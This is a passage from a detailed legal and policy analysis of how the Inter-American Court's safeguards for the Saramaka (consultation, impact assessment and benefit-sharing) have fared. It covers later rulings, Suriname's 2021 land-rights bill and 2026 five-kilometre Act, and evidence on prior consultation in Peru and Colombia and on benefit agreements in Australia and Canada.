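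The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the agreement was legally flawed, because it did not result from adequate consultation and the judges could not conclude that the Rama and Kriol had agreed freely. The March minutes did not correct these defects. Nicaragua did not take part in the proceedings and refused to let the judges visit, so it could have benefited from its silence if the communities had carried the burden of proving what happened in each assembly.

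On several other points the Court made the rules stricter or clearer:

- The state must consult before parliament adopts a law that approves such a project, and must complete the impact study before it grants the concession.
- A people's seats in a regional council do not replace consultation through its own institutions. Nicaragua's Supreme Court had ruled that the council's approval was enough.
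- A community without title has the same right to consultation as one with title.
- The people concerned must be able to participate in the impact assessment. The Court had set this requirement in a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, after giving the Saramaka's lawyers no clear answer to the same request in 2008.

The state had also interfered in the choice of leaders. *Expanding Frontiers of Indigenous Self-Determination*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, recounts that a judge suspended the certification of the Bluefields community's representative in 2014. After a new election, two people claimed to represent the community. In 2019 the state refused to certify the authorities whom the Rama and Kriol had elected. The Court found that this interference violated the communities' political rights and their right to take part in cultural life. The finding strengthens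 the 2008 rule that a people chooses its own representatives. But the judges would not say how many members of the Rama and Kriol government had to be present for a valid decision, leaving internal disputes for the people themselves to settle.

### From the size of a project to the kind of harm

In paragraph 240 of the Nicaraguan judgment, the Court repeated that large-scale projects with a major impact require consent. It then added that consent is due "at least" for actions of fundamental importance to a community's well-being, cultural heritage or traditional way of life, including its rights over land and resources. This covers resettlement, possible displacement and danger to the people's survival. The Court relied mainly on a 2018 study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The added sentence is the judgment's most important on consent, but the Court did not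 need it to decide the case.

If the Court applies this passage, the consent threshold will change considerably. If a fifty-hectare gold concession polluted the main river with mercury, the Saramaka could now argue that the river is fundamental to their way of life, whatever the size of the mine. The ministry would also find it harder to keep ten small concessions below the threshold by granting them one by one, at least once their combined effect on the river became clear.

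There are reasons to read the judgment cautiously. The canal was enormous, so the judges did not have to decide whether a small project can require consent. They did not say who decides what is fundamental. They also held that the missing and defective talks and the late impact study violated the right to prior, free and informed consultation, rather than a separate right to refuse.

The passage also bears on whether a people can agree to a project that threatens its existence. The Court wrote that consent is required when a project endangers survival, which implies that a people may accept some danger. A few paragraphs earlier, it repeated that a restriction must not deny survival. Together, the two statements suggest that a people may consent to a serious risk, but that a project certain to end its existence as a people remains unlawful even with consent. The judges did not explain the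 difference, and in practice it will be hard to tell when a grave danger to survival becomes a denial of it.

A few months later, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided *Caso Pueblo Indígena U’wa y sus miembros Vs. Colombia* (2024), a case about the U'wa of Colombia that covers several oil and gas blocks, a pipeline and mining titles. Mongabay's *U’wa people await implementation of landmark court ruling against Colombian govt* (2025) reports that the U'wa had complained of exploration and drilling since the 1990s, and that nobody had obtained their free, prior and informed consent. The Court found violations of their rights to property, prior consultation and cultural life, among others.

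According to International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, Colombia must ensure that the U'wa participate in any ongoing extractive projects and guarantee that these projects do not harm their cultural rights. The first requirement is an ordinary participation order, which implies that extraction may continue. The second could be stricter than the survival limit, since a project can harm a people's culture long before it denies their survival. How much the second requirement adds will depend on whether the Court, when it supervises the judgment, lets Colombia decide what counts as harm.

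### Peoples whom the state must not contact

All three safeguards assume that the state can talk to the people concerned, but the Tagaeri and Taromenane of the Ecuadorian Amazon avoid contact with outsiders. They live in and around Yasuní National Park, where the state had allowed oil operations near and within areas they use. Attacks killed members of these peoples in 2003, 2006 and 2013. Indigenous Peoples Rights International's *Xanharu* (2026), a digest of recent rulings, includes their case, the Court's first about peoples in isolation. The Court decided it in September 2024 and published the judgment in March 2025.

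Officials cannot meet people in isolation without ending the isolation, and even brief contact can expose them to diseases to which they have no immunity. Assessors cannot ask them which streams they drink from, and a share of the oil revenue would be of no use to them. The Court treated their isolation as an exercise of self-determination that the state must respect. It also applied a precautionary approach, under which Ecuador must protect them even when it is scientifically uncertain whether oil work would harm them.

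The Inter-American Commission had argued in a 2013 report that any assessment of whether isolated peoples consent must take account of their rejection of outsiders. This seems right, because a people that avoids strangers, and sometimes drives them away with spears, can reasonably be taken to oppose an oil road. Treating silence as permission would give the least protection to the peoples who most want to be left alone.

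The rule has therefore become stricter for these peoples. The state cannot gain the right to extract by following a procedure, and must keep harmful activity away from them. The Court required Ecuador to keep oil operations from affecting the Tagaeri and Taromenane, and to carry out the result of a 2023 referendum in which Ecuadorians voted to leave Block 43's oil in the ground. It did not prohibit oil production everywhere in the region.

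The Saramaka could not rely directly on most of this, because they can speak for themselves. The precautionary approach may be more useful to them. If a study cannot establish whether a mine's waste would reach the river, they could argue that the state must act on the risk without waiting for proof.

### The climate opinion

In May 2025 the Court adopted an advisory opinion on the climate emergency at the request of Chile and Colombia. The Court uses its advisory opinions as authority in later cases, as it did with its 2017 opinion on impact assessments, although they do not decide disputes or order anyone to pay.

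The opinion recognised a right to a healthy climate and set a demanding standard of care for states. It makes the impact assessment stricter by requiring states to include climate effects when they assess projects that could cause significant climate harm. A study of a large logging concession would then have to consider the carbon in the trees, which the Saramaka's lawyers had wanted to count when valuing the benefits. States must also ensure prior consultation of indigenous and tribal peoples, where it applies, in decisions about the climate, so a government cannot avoid the safeguards by calling a dam or a mine a climate measure.

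The opinion did not give peoples a general right to refuse projects, but the Court did conclude that international law absolutely prohibits human conduct that irreversibly damages the ecological balance on which life depends. In theory, no consultation or payment could lift this prohibition. It seems aimed at destruction on a very large scale, though, and would be difficult to apply to a single gold concession.

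### Has the Court ever stopped a project?

The Court has never barred a project for which the state had met all three safeguards. In the concession cases it has decided, the state had failed at least one of them, usually the first, so the Court has not had to decide whether meeting all three is enough. Under the 2007 judgment, it should sometimes not be enough, because a project must also be necessary and proportionate and respect the survival limit.

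The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also not enforced a people's refusal, and the Nicaraguan case shows how cautious it has been. The communities' representatives asked it to annul the consent agreement and the two canal laws, and to declare a related constitutional amendment inapplicable to the canal. They added that the concession had automatically lapsed in 2019, so annulment would have done Nicaragua little harm. The Court ordered only that Nicaragua consult the communities adequately before any future legal act on the canal that could affect their land. It considered this sufficient to deal with the laws and found nothing in the amendment incompatible with the Convention.

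Even an order to stop mining in *Agua Caliente* would have been a response to the lack of title and consultation, not recognition of a community veto. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Government of Guatemala lawsuit re Indigenous rights violations in Guatemala* reports that the Court ordered an immediate stop to all mining. But when the Court itself cited its orders from that case a year later, it cited them for a more modest duty to protect the community's use and enjoyment of its land until it has title.

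These interim orders have become looser in one respect. In 2007 the Court barred Suriname from acts that would affect the untitled land unless the Saramaka consented. In 2024 it told Nicaragua to protect the Bluefields community's property and guarantee its use or enjoyment until the state had issued a proper title, but did not repeat the condition about consent. It is much easier to establish whether people agreed to a road than whether the road interferes with their enjoyment of the land, which a government can dispute at length.

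The referendum order in the Tagaeri and Taromenane case comes closest to a ban, but Ecuador's voters had already decided to leave the oil in the ground. The Court made that decision part of an international judgment, which is valuable if a later government wants to reopen the wells, but it did not have to decide whether the isolated peoples could have stopped production on their own. In *Alcântara* (2024), about a Brazilian space launch centre on the land of communities descended from escaped slaves, the Court again found that the state had failed to consult, but did not order the centre to close.

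This caution is defensible when a state has never properly consulted a people, because the judges do not know what the people would have decided with full information, and a permanent ban would take that decision away from the people. The defence is less convincing when the people's answer is well known, as with the Sarayaku and the U'wa. The caution also gives governments a weak incentive to consult first. A state that skips the consultation risks an order to pay compensation and consult later, and the U'wa waited 22 years and six months just for their petition to reach the Court.

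The Court would have to decide whether a state needs a people's consent if the state consulted them properly about a large mine, commissioned a sound study, offered a fair share of the profits, and then granted the concession despite their clear refusal. Under paragraph 134 of the Saramaka judgment, the people should win.

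## Have the safeguards protected the Saramaka?

Nineteen years after the judgment, the Saramaka have no title to their territory, and Surinamese law does not recognise them as a people that can own land or go to court. Loggers and gold miners work in their forest without their approval. In November 2026 a law came into force that bars the government from granting new rights near villages without the residents' consent. The government says this law does not recognise collective ownership.

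### What became of the orders

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reviewed Suriname's compliance in an order of 23 November 2011. Four of the 2007 orders required only money or publicity: the Dutch publication, the radio broadcasts, the development fund and the reimbursement of costs. These four do not limit a ministry's power to give Saramaka timber to a company. The progress Suriname has made has mostly been on orders of this kind.

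The orders that would limit it remain largely unfulfilled. *Overheid mag geen concessies meer uitgeven binnen beschermde gebieden zonder FPIC* (Atmo, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the government was still studying boundary maps and promised to settle the boundaries with the communities. The government also planned to record how each community governs itself, as a basis for recognising traditional authorities in law.

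The complaints of 2011 about a road and a stone-mining concession were followed by a dispute over gold. In 2013 the Court asked Suriname to report on a concession for IAMGOLD, the Canadian company that then ran the country's Rosebel gold mine. Until Suriname grants the Saramaka title, it needs their consent to any concession that affects their land. But a request for a report does not suspend a concession, and the Court depends heavily on the information the state sends it. In Forest Peoples Programme's *Case of the Saramaka People (Monitoring Compliance)* (2021), the Saramaka's lawyers complained that Suriname was not giving the Court adequate information or evidence on any of the outstanding issues.

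They also told the Court that the state and the Saramaka had held no formal, focused talks about the judgment for almost a decade. This is one side's account, but the government could have refuted it with minutes if such talks had taken place. The lawyers were responding to letters, forwarded by the Court, about Balingsoela, a Saramaka community of about 1,500 people. The Court was therefore still supervising the case nearly fourteen years after deciding it.

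Suriname has been slow to provide even the money ordered in its other big land case, that of the Kaliña and Lokono. The Court decided the case in 2015, but in December 2026 the government had only begun to set up the fund that the judgment requires. It plans to pay US$1 million into the fund in instalments between early 2027 and early 2028.

### Logging, gold and roads

*Suriname’s Saamaka tribe turns to mapping and documenting*, an Associated Press report (Grattan, 2026), describes a Saramaka patrol on Ebbatop, a forested mountain that was supposed to be untouched. The men spent a night in an empty camp that they believed Chinese loggers had used. Halfway up the mountain the next day, they found an abandoned excavator with an attachment for tearing down trees. They also found another camp near the summit. Navaldo Vola, who led the group, said they had known that people came there but not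 that those people were logging.

From a helicopter, the reporters saw new roads and small clearings pushing into largely intact forest. According to Grattan, much of the logging and gold mining on the territory is illegal, and the Saramaka authorities have approved none of it. A miner who never applies for a permit bypasses the three safeguards, but the state is still at fault because the 2007 order forbids it to tolerate such mining. The state is also at fault for the operations it has permitted. *Securing Afro-Descendants’ Land Rights Can Protect Latin America’s Forests* (2026), which Jabini wrote with three co-authors for the World Resources Institute, describes operations that pollute rivers and clear forest, often under concessions that the government granted without the community's consent. Jabini testified for the Saramaka in 2007 and is now managing director of the Association of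 Saamaka Communities, so he is a party to the dispute as well as a witness.

Roads may do the most lasting damage, because they let other people in. The Palmera road began to expand in 2022 despite Saramaka opposition and is now about 253 km long, according to the community's mapping. It opens up one of the most important areas that the clans have traditionally protected for spiritual, cultural or historical reasons. Roads also have benefits. When Jabini first went to Paramaribo to continue his education, part of the journey took four days by boat, and later roads cut such journeys to hours. The Saramaka might well have agreed to a road that avoided the protected forests if someone had asked them in time.

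In November 2025 they began a project called Apaki, named after a calabash container for preserving food, to document the forests that the clans protect. Researchers look for new clearings on satellite images, and patrols or helicopter flights then check them. Some of the changes were in places so remote that community members at first struggled to believe the images. The maps may be as useful in court as Peter Poole's map was in 2007, but they do not give the Saramaka title to their land. The work also carries risks, and Jabini said he had received a death threat.

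John Goedschalk, who advises the president on climate and biodiversity finance, told the Associated Press that Saramaka monitoring could help the government enforce the law "where the State alone cannot reach". He said that the president had imposed a moratorium on new gold-mining concessions and extensions, and that talks with Saramaka leaders about forest protection were taking place that month. Jabini said he knew of no such plans. Both men could be right if the government had approached other leaders, but the Saramaka choose their own representatives and should not have to learn of the talks from a reporter. The moratorium is useful, but as Goedschalk described it, it covers only gold and not timber, and the president can presumably lift it.

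In late 2026, the Association of Saamaka Communities also took its complaint to a UN conference in Armenia, where it demanded that Suriname carry out the judgment and act against illegal gold mining and uncontrolled logging, according to Times of Suriname's *VSG eist op COP17 erkenning collectieve grondenrechten*.

### How much forest has gone?

Grattan reports that Suriname's tribal territories have lost nearly 154,000 hectares of forest since 2001, about twice the area of New York City. The country as a whole lost about 200,000 hectares of humid primary forest between 2002 and 2025, according to data he cites from Global Nature Watch, a satellite monitoring service.

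The safeguards are difficult to judge by these numbers. The first covers all the tribal territories, not only the Saramaka's, and starts six years before the judgment. Dividing it by the second would not give the tribal share of the national loss, because the second counts only humid primary forest.

Satellite measurements of this kind also show only that trees have disappeared, not who removed them or with what permission. A family's new garden may count as loss, just like a gold pit, but a company that takes scattered large trees may leave a canopy that looks almost whole from above. A count of lost trees would also largely miss blocked creeks.

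The loss is still small compared with the size of the forest. Inside Climate News' *Want To Fight Climate Change?* estimates that the unrecognised land claims of Maroon and Indigenous peoples in Suriname cover more than 10.5 million hectares. If the tribal territories in the Associated Press figure are roughly the same land, they have lost about 1.5 per cent of it in a quarter of a century. The reporters in the helicopter also found far less damage than in Colombia, Peru or Brazil. Remoteness has probably protected the forest more than the judgment has. If so, the forest will become less safe as the roads advance.

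World Resources Institute research comparing Afro-descendant lands in Brazil, Colombia and Suriname concludes that legal recognition can help protect forests if the state enforces it. Suriname has not recognised the territory of any Afro-descendant or Indigenous people, so it provides evidence only about land without recognition.

### The collective rights bill of 2021

Suriname came closest to carrying out the main orders when, on 15 June 2021, President Chandrikapersad Santokhi sent parliament a bill on the collective rights of indigenous and tribal peoples. Its ten articles would have made each people a legal person, with representatives it appointed under its own customs. The peoples would have owned the territories shown on attached maps, and nobody could have sold, transferred or mortgaged the land.

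The bill required consent in more cases than the Court did. Article 6 required it at every stage of any project that might affect a people's territory or rights, so even a small gold concession on titled land would have needed it. But the bill was carelessly drafted. Article 3 granted the right to consent only for measures that might have a "significant impact", and a ministry could have used those words to argue that projects with less impact did not need consent.

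The bill also gave the peoples a fair share of the benefits from natural resources in their territories but set no formula for calculating that share. None of the ten articles mentioned impact assessments.

Under the bill, an old concession would have lapsed if its holder had not met its conditions in time. If the holder was already working inside a people's territory, the people, the ministry and the holder would have had six months to agree on terms, and the concession would have been suspended if they failed. This would have given the Saramaka bargaining power over loggers already on their land.

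Passing the bill would not by itself have given the Saramaka title, because a later law had to fix the boundaries and another had to set up a special chamber to hear appeals. Forest Peoples Programme told the Court that the bill was "some progress". It said indigenous and tribal representatives had taken part in drafting an earlier version, but the government had then revised the text without their formal participation, according to the organisation. The 2007 judgment had required Suriname to consult the Saramaka on such laws.

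The bill then stalled. A commission to guide it through parliament took office on 2 February 2023, according to Key News' *Minister Emanuel installeert commissie collectieve rechten inheemsen en tribale volken*, and parliament debated the bill that year. Santokhi later decided to appoint another commission to prepare amendments, although one already existed. In Key News' *Nog een extra commissie om grondenrechten aan te pakken*, a minister defended the slow progress by pointing out that Suriname had never come this far.

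By February 2025 the government was losing the support of the people the bill was meant for. Suriname Herald's *Emanuel grondenrechtenvraagstuk is gevoelig maar wet komt eraan* (2025) quotes Gracia Emanuel, the minister for regional development, telling people to stay calm because the law was coming. That month VIDS, the association of indigenous village heads, rejected the amended text, and Forest Peoples Programme published its objections in *VIDS repudiates government U-turn in amended draft law* (2025). Santokhi left office that year without passing the bill.

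His successor, Jennifer Simons, also promised to resolve the issue. On 14 October 2025 she accepted a protocol on how to seek consent from indigenous peoples, along with maps of their lands. She said the two sides could start talking before everything was in order, according to VIDS's *Toespraak van de President i.v.m. ontvangst Nationaal FPIC-protocol van Inheemse volken* (2025). Fourteen months later, her government was still putting together a group of experts and traditional leaders to work out how to recognise collective rights.

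### The Act of 2026

In the meantime Simons turned to an older and narrower law, the Act on the Protection of Residential and Living Areas. Parliament had approved it on 22 December 2017, when Simons was speaker and one of the bill's four sponsors, but no president brought it into force for almost nine years. According to Gallant's *Inheemse en Tribale organisaties eisen opschorting 5-kilometerwet en erkenning collectieve grondenrechten* (2026), Simons ratified it on 23 November 2026. It appeared in the official gazette on 27 November as S.B. 2026 no. 122 and took effect the next day.

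De Nationale Assemblée, Suriname's parliament, approved the *Wet Bescherming Woon- en Leefgebieden*, which people call the five-kilometre law. The approved text places each registered village inside a protected circle about 10 km across, with an area of about 79 square kilometres. To find the centre, officials choose four points on the edge of the village, as far apart as possible, and connect them with two crossing lines. Inside the circle, the state may not issue new land, mining or other rights, and any right it grants in breach of this rule is automatically void.

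The two exceptions are projects that the state carries out under an approved development plan with the community's consent, and economic activities that the community itself decides on. The Act therefore narrows the 1982 decree, under which any project in an approved plan could override the villagers' rights. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because one sentence requires the community's consent while the next mentions only talks held under the consent procedure. The explanatory memorandum supports the stricter reading.

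The final boundaries were still unpublished in early December. The government said that traditional leaders had asked it to define the areas more precisely, and that it had enlarged the zones in several places. It had adopted a decree with a new map but was still preparing it for publication.

| | 2007 judgment | 2021 bill | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the land | The people | The people | The state |
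| Area | The whole traditional territory | Territories on maps, with final boundaries to follow | Zones around registered villages |
| The people as a legal person | Required | Yes | No |
| When consent is needed | For anything affecting the land before title, for large projects afterwards | At every stage of a project that may affect the territory | For new rights inside the zones |
| Active old concessions | The state must review them | Suspended if talks fail | Remain valid |
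| Share of benefits | Reasonable | Fair, with no formula | Not mentioned |
| Position in December 2026 | Largely unfulfilled | Not passed | In force |

Inside the zones, the Act is a real improvement. A village can refuse a fifty-hectare gold concession on its creek, and if a ministry grants it anyway, the permit is void under Surinamese law and also breaches an international judgment. It is less clear who could ask a judge to confirm that the permit is void. The Act does not make the Saramaka a legal person, so an individual villager might have to sue.

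The Act gives the most security to the loggers who have cut the most, which is the opposite of what the Saramaka need. A concession inside a zone lapses if its holder has failed to meet the conditions in time, but survives if the holder has complied and either made substantial investments or started operating. The Court ordered a review of old concessions, but the Act does not provide for one.

### Villages or territory?

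In paragraph 114 of its 2007 judgment, the Court rejected protection limited to villages and farm plots. The new zones go further by including some of the forest around the houses, but the Act still uses the houses as its starting point. The memorandum lists the buildings and places that determine the extent of a village, including meeting houses, schools, medical posts, cemeteries and landing places, but not the places where people hunt or fish. The Act also amends the article of the 1982 decree that Suriname had relied on before the Court.

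Ebbatop, for example, is a mountain that the patrol reached only after a night in the forest, so it may well be more than five kilometres from any village. If it is, and the new map doesn't include it, the state could still grant a logging concession there without breaching the Act. The concession would breach the 2007 order, which covers the whole territory, but the Saramaka could not enforce that order through the Act.

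The village heads of VIDS rejected the Act again in late August 2026 and urged Simons not to bring it into force. "We do not live in a radius of 5 kilometres," their leaders said in Starnieuws' *VIDS keert zich opnieuw tegen Wet Bescherming Woon- en Leefgebieden* (2026). They had already mapped their traditional lands and thought the government had taken too little account of those maps. In Times of Suriname's *VIDS*, they called the Act a step back, based on the colonial idea that the state decides which areas indigenous communities may have.

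VIDS represents indigenous villages, not the Saramaka, but Maroon organisations made similar objections. The Association of Saamaka Communities was one of seven groups that asked the president in August not to rush the Act. According to Starnieuws' *Mulokot en partners* (2026), the groups acknowledged that the living areas need protection but feared that a temporary law would become an excuse to delay recognition again.

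After the Act took effect, nine indigenous and tribal organisations gave the president fourteen days to respond to their demand that she suspend its implementation and set a timetable for recognising their land rights. They objected that the land remains state property, that old concessions continue, and that the government can change the maps by decree. The government used a decree to enlarge the zones, but a later government could shrink them the same way.

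The government mainly argues that the Act is a precaution, not the final settlement. Simons said in August that it would stop officials from granting rights in these areas "overnight" (Starnieuws, *Simons kondigt bescherming woongebieden en strengere aanpak illegale activiteiten aan*, 2026). Her adviser Edgar Dikan argued that the state was deliberately limiting its own powers, which would create legal certainty and prevent conflicts (Times of Suriname, *Regering en VIDS zetten overleg voort*). The 2017 memorandum gives a similar reason, that the state should not keep granting rights while the parties are still negotiating about the land.

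This is a good argument for some temporary protection, because settling the boundaries will take time and companies will keep applying for concessions in the meantime. But it does not justify ending the protection a few kilometres from the village, when the Court had already ordered temporary protection for the whole territory. The critics' fear of delay is also well founded, because the 2021 bill has yet to pass and the Act itself took almost nine years.

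The two sides also disagree about whether the communities consented to the Act. Starnieuws' *President wacht reactie Traditioneel Gezag af* (2026) reports that Simons postponed the Act in July because traditional leaders wanted time to study it. More talks followed, and the government enlarged some of the zones. By the Court's standards this looks like consultation, since the leaders' views changed the plan, but not like consent, because VIDS had told Simons not to proceed. The nine organisations accept that talks may have taken place but say nobody has shown that all the communities took part in a full consent procedure.

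The Court held in 2008 that Suriname and the Saramaka must jointly determine the content of legislation on Saramaka territory. The government could argue that a law restricting only the state needs nobody's consent, but the Act also confirms the rights of companies already working on the land.

### Too weak, or never applied?

The judgment has done little for the Saramaka. Either the safeguards were so weak that Suriname could follow them and still let companies do serious harm, or Suriname never applied them.

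There is no known concession on Saramaka land for which the state consulted the people properly, completed an independent assessment first and then shared the proceeds. Reports from the territory describe concessions that the government granted without consent, the expansion of a road despite the people's opposition, and illegal mining. If the safeguards had been applied but were too weak, there should be minutes of consultations, independent impact studies or revenue-sharing agreements for concessions that did damage anyway. Nicaragua could at least produce minutes and a signed agreement for its canal, although both were flawed.

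Suriname also ignored the rule requiring consent for new concessions before titling, which is even stronger evidence that it did not apply the judgment. Supporters of indigenous rights could hardly ask for a stricter rule. A lower consent threshold or a fixed percentage of the profits would have made no difference to a ministry that did not ask for consent at all.

The facts favour the second explanation, but the design of the safeguards is also partly at fault, because it provides for weak enforcement, whatever the merits of the requirements themselves. The Court relied on the government that wanted the concessions to apply the safeguards, and it did not order that permits granted in breach of them should be void. For years, when Suriname broke the rules, it faced little more than letters and requests for reports.

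Perfect compliance with the safeguards would also not have dealt with the illegal mining. Stopping it requires police and inspectors as well as law. Land title might help, because the Saramaka could then exclude intruders in their own name, but someone would still have to travel for days to reach the mountain and remove the miners' excavators.

It is not yet known whether the safeguards would protect the Saramaka if Suriname did apply them. The new zones may provide a partial test the first time a company asks for a concession inside one and the village refuses. That would show whether the government respects a refusal, but it would show little about impact assessments or benefit-sharing, which the Act does not require.

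## What have consultation and benefit-sharing achieved elsewhere?

Peru has used the first safeguard, consultation, far more often than Suriname. Convention 169 took effect in Peru in February 1995, but the government held no consultation until October 2013, two years after it passed a consultation law. By December 2019 it had completed 51, including nineteen about mining and eleven about oil and gas (Alva-Arévalo 2020, *De la teoría a la práctica*). An undated document published by WECAN, an environmental network, gives a later official total of 83.

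All eleven oil and gas consultations ended in agreement. In *El peligroso nexo entre la industria extractiva, los territorios indígenas*, Torres Wong (2019) reports from her own research that every consultation studied on an extractive project in Bolivia, Peru and Mexico also ended in agreement, including those on dozens of mining and oil projects in fragile ecosystems. It is hard to believe that every one of these projects was good enough for an informed people to accept.

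### Why did everyone agree?

Alva-Arévalo read the minutes of 55 internal meetings at which communities and their organisations discussed the eleven oil and gas proposals. Most communities met only once, for about six hours on average, and some decided within two hours. The contracts could run for 30 years.

Several groups complained that Perupetro, the state oil company that ran the early consultations, had not shown them the model contract or an environmental study. For eight of the eleven blocks, Perupetro promised to arrange copies of the studies once there was a contractor, so the studies apparently came later. These communities therefore had to decide without the prior assessment that the Saramaka judgment requires.

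Some people did not understand what they were deciding. The Kakataibo asked how they could explain the proposal at home when those who had attended the presentations had not understood it. Another community approved the contract and suggested that its leaders review the terms afterwards, although nobody had offered a later review.

Other communities had a fair idea of what they wanted. The Capanahua asked for a permanent doctor, a laboratory technician with a microscope, schools, drinking water and latrines. The Awajún said they had agreed because oil would bring jobs and fund a health post and schools. Alva-Arévalo concludes that most communities agreed mainly because they hoped for economic benefits.

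A conscientious ministry could correct the short meetings and missing documents, which are failures of enforcement. The lack of doctors is a different problem, because better presentations and an extra week of discussion will not give a village another way to get a clinic if it believes that only oil will bring one. Torres Wong adds that indigenous groups often do not see refusal as a real option because the state defines the talks so narrowly. Still, a community that accepts oil extraction in return for a school may have made a sensible choice, and the minutes of a six-hour meeting are poor evidence of whether it did.

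The count of agreements also leaves out some refusals. When Perupetro noticed that an Ashéninka organisation in the Gran Pajonal opposed its presence, it moved the western boundary of block 175 to exclude the organisation. The refusal changed the project, but the consultation still counts as having ended in agreement. Elsewhere the opponents lost. Lizardo Cauper, an indigenous leader, told Alva-Arévalo that if three of five peoples accepted a proposal, Perupetro treated the other two as bound. A community may decide by majority if that is its custom, but that does not entitle neighbouring communities to decide for it.

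### What stopped or changed projects?

Before Peru's consultation law, Perupetro held public meetings about new oil and gas blocks, but these fell well short of consultation in the Saramaka sense. *Contesting the hydrocarbon frontiers* (Schilling-Vacaflor, Flemmer and Hujber, 2018) used Perupetro's own reports to analyse 150 of these meetings, held between 2007 and 2012 and covering 72 blocks. Both indigenous and non-indigenous people took part, but the study found that Perupetro organised the meetings in ways that excluded some of those affected.

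Consultations often worked as persuasion. Perupetro surveyed participants, usually only 10 to 20 people, before and after each of 26 events, and found them more favourable to oil afterwards every time. In San Martín, opponents called off a protest march because many of its organisers had joined the lunch that Perupetro provided. The company also named critics in its reports to the energy ministry and recommended ways to weaken resistance.

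The effect did not last everywhere. Schilling-Vacaflor and her co-authors used the Peruvian ombudsperson's monthly conflict reports to follow 13 of the 72 blocks until 2016, and added later news:

- Companies gave up their concessions in blocks 64, 76, 123 and 129 after conflicts with local people.
- Two blocks in the Puno region went back to the state or saw their projects postponed.
- In March 2017 the Supreme Court annulled the contract for block 116 because the state had violated the right to consultation and consent.

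That makes at least seven of thirteen, but these were the most disputed blocks, so we can infer little about ordinary ones from this proportion. The researchers also warn that the effect of protest is hard to isolate because companies usually give economic reasons for leaving. Disputes can also continue after a company leaves. The ombudsperson was still reporting on block 64 three years after the oil company Talisman left.

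Communities resisted most where they had already had bad experiences with extraction or had a working local economy to defend. There was little opposition in the central Amazon, where people had no severe experiences of this kind and no strong local organisations critical of the industry. Torres Wong also finds that groups with other sources of income are more likely to try to stop a polluting project. Her book on the three countries concludes that social mobilisation prevents extraction more effectively than consultation does. *The right to decide*, a comparison of Mexico, Ecuador and Peru, similarly credits mass protests, lawsuits and blockades with changing decisions, but finds that the state's control over the resources remained unchallenged.

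The legal right to consultation gave judges a reason to annul the contract for Block 116. Protest alone might have driven the company out, but it could not have given them that reason. The state had created the block in 2006 without consulting the Awajún and Wampis. Ministries usually rejected demands for consultation on older blocks by arguing that the 2011 law was not retroactive, although Convention 169 had bound Peru since 1995. The two peoples combined protest with a lawsuit and won after eleven years.

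### Avoiding the duty to consult

A state can also avoid a difficult consultation by deciding that nobody is affected. Jaskoski's *Environmental Violence Engaged* (2024) examines this practice in three conflicts in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru. Jaskoski chose the cases from a larger set of major conflicts, so they show how officials avoid consultation but not how often.

In the Colombian case, which began in the oilfields of Putumayo, the interior ministry concluded after a field visit in 2006 that no indigenous community was present in the project area, because the formally recognised lands of the Nasa and the community of the Awá did not overlap the zone of "direct influence". In 2014 the environmental licensing agency approved 100 more wells, again without consultation and despite an agreement with nearby communities to stop at 39. About 400 people blocked access to the site, and 48 were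 wounded in the protests.

The Nasa and the Awá went to court in 2015. The Nasa described dead birds, leaking wells and polluted water, and asked for a consultation, hoping to change the project to protect their land. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ordered consultation and compensation but let the oil production continue because it considered Putumayo's oil crucial for national development.

The ministry's refusal to consult was an enforcement failure, which the court corrected. But the decision to let the oil flow reflects a weakness in the right itself, since the Nasa had won their case and still could not stop the damage during the talks. A government can call almost any large oilfield crucial for development, and the test of necessity and proportionality in the Saramaka case was supposed to prevent such a claim from being enough on its own.

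In Peru, the ministry that attracts investment also runs the consultations. In Colombia, the interior ministry runs them and a different agency grants environmental licences, but officials still drew the affected area narrowly. In Bolivia, communities can claim consultation only on land to which they hold title. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected this distinction between titled and untitled land in its 2024 judgment against Nicaragua.

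Schilling-Vacaflor and Flemmer (2015), in *Conflict transformation through prior consultation*, studied how Peru wrote its law on prior consultation. They conducted interviews and observed the talks on the law's regulations. They identify three missing conditions: state bodies that can balance interests fairly, measures to reduce the inequality of power, and joint decisions that bind both sides. The first two would help a state carry out the Saramaka judgment properly. The third goes beyond the judgment, which leaves the final decision on most projects with the state.

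### What makes a benefit agreement worth having?

O'Faircheallaigh explains in *Aboriginal-mining company contractual agreements in Australia and Canada* that contracts between mining companies and Aboriginal communities are now standard practice in both countries. The two countries are therefore a useful test of benefit-sharing. O'Faircheallaigh has analysed 45 negotiations across Australia's main mining regions and followed four others in detail in Australia and Canada.

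The results vary widely. *Explaining outcomes from negotiated agreements in Australia and Canada* (2021) reports that some groups gain substantial income, a significant role in environmental management and extra protection for their heritage. Other agreements bring in very little money. A duty to share benefits, like the one in the Saramaka judgment, therefore does not ensure a good share, even in rich countries with long experience of such contracts.

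A signature does not produce the benefits either. O'Faircheallaigh (2002), in *Implementation*, called the carrying out of agreements their forgotten dimension. The promises Peru made in its oil consultations show how much depends on the wording. Alva-Arévalo lists them by block:

| Promise | Number of blocks | What it obliges someone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Perupetro will pass requests for health care, schools and other services to the responsible authorities | 8 | Send the request |
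| Perupetro will tell the energy ministry that the peoples want their share of oil revenue paid to them directly | 5 | Send the message |
| The contract will make the company responsible for cleaning up and restoring polluted land | 4 | Repair the damage |
| The state will guarantee a social fund for development projects and environmental monitoring | 1 | Create the fund |

Under Peruvian law, consultation agreements are binding, and communities can sue to enforce them. But Perupetro can fulfil the first two promises by writing a letter. One of its representatives told Alva-Arévalo in 2015 that it had committed to forwarding the requests and, in some cases, following them up. A people that wanted a clinic would need the agreement to specify the authority responsible, a budget and a date, and might need help with a lawsuit if the clinic wasn't delivered by then.

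The promise of a fund came in block 192, now Peru's oldest oil block. According to the minutes, the indigenous organisations there had clear aims and knew their rights and the oil industry well. They also had decades of experience with pollution from the block. This is only one case, but it fits the evidence from the protests, where people who knew what extraction had done elsewhere were harder to satisfy with general promises.

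O'Faircheallaigh warns that benefit agreements also raise major issues for a community's relations with government, environmental groups and the courts. For example, a community that promised not to oppose a mine would lose much of the leverage that the Awajún and Wampis used in block 116.

### Does it matter who pays the assessors?

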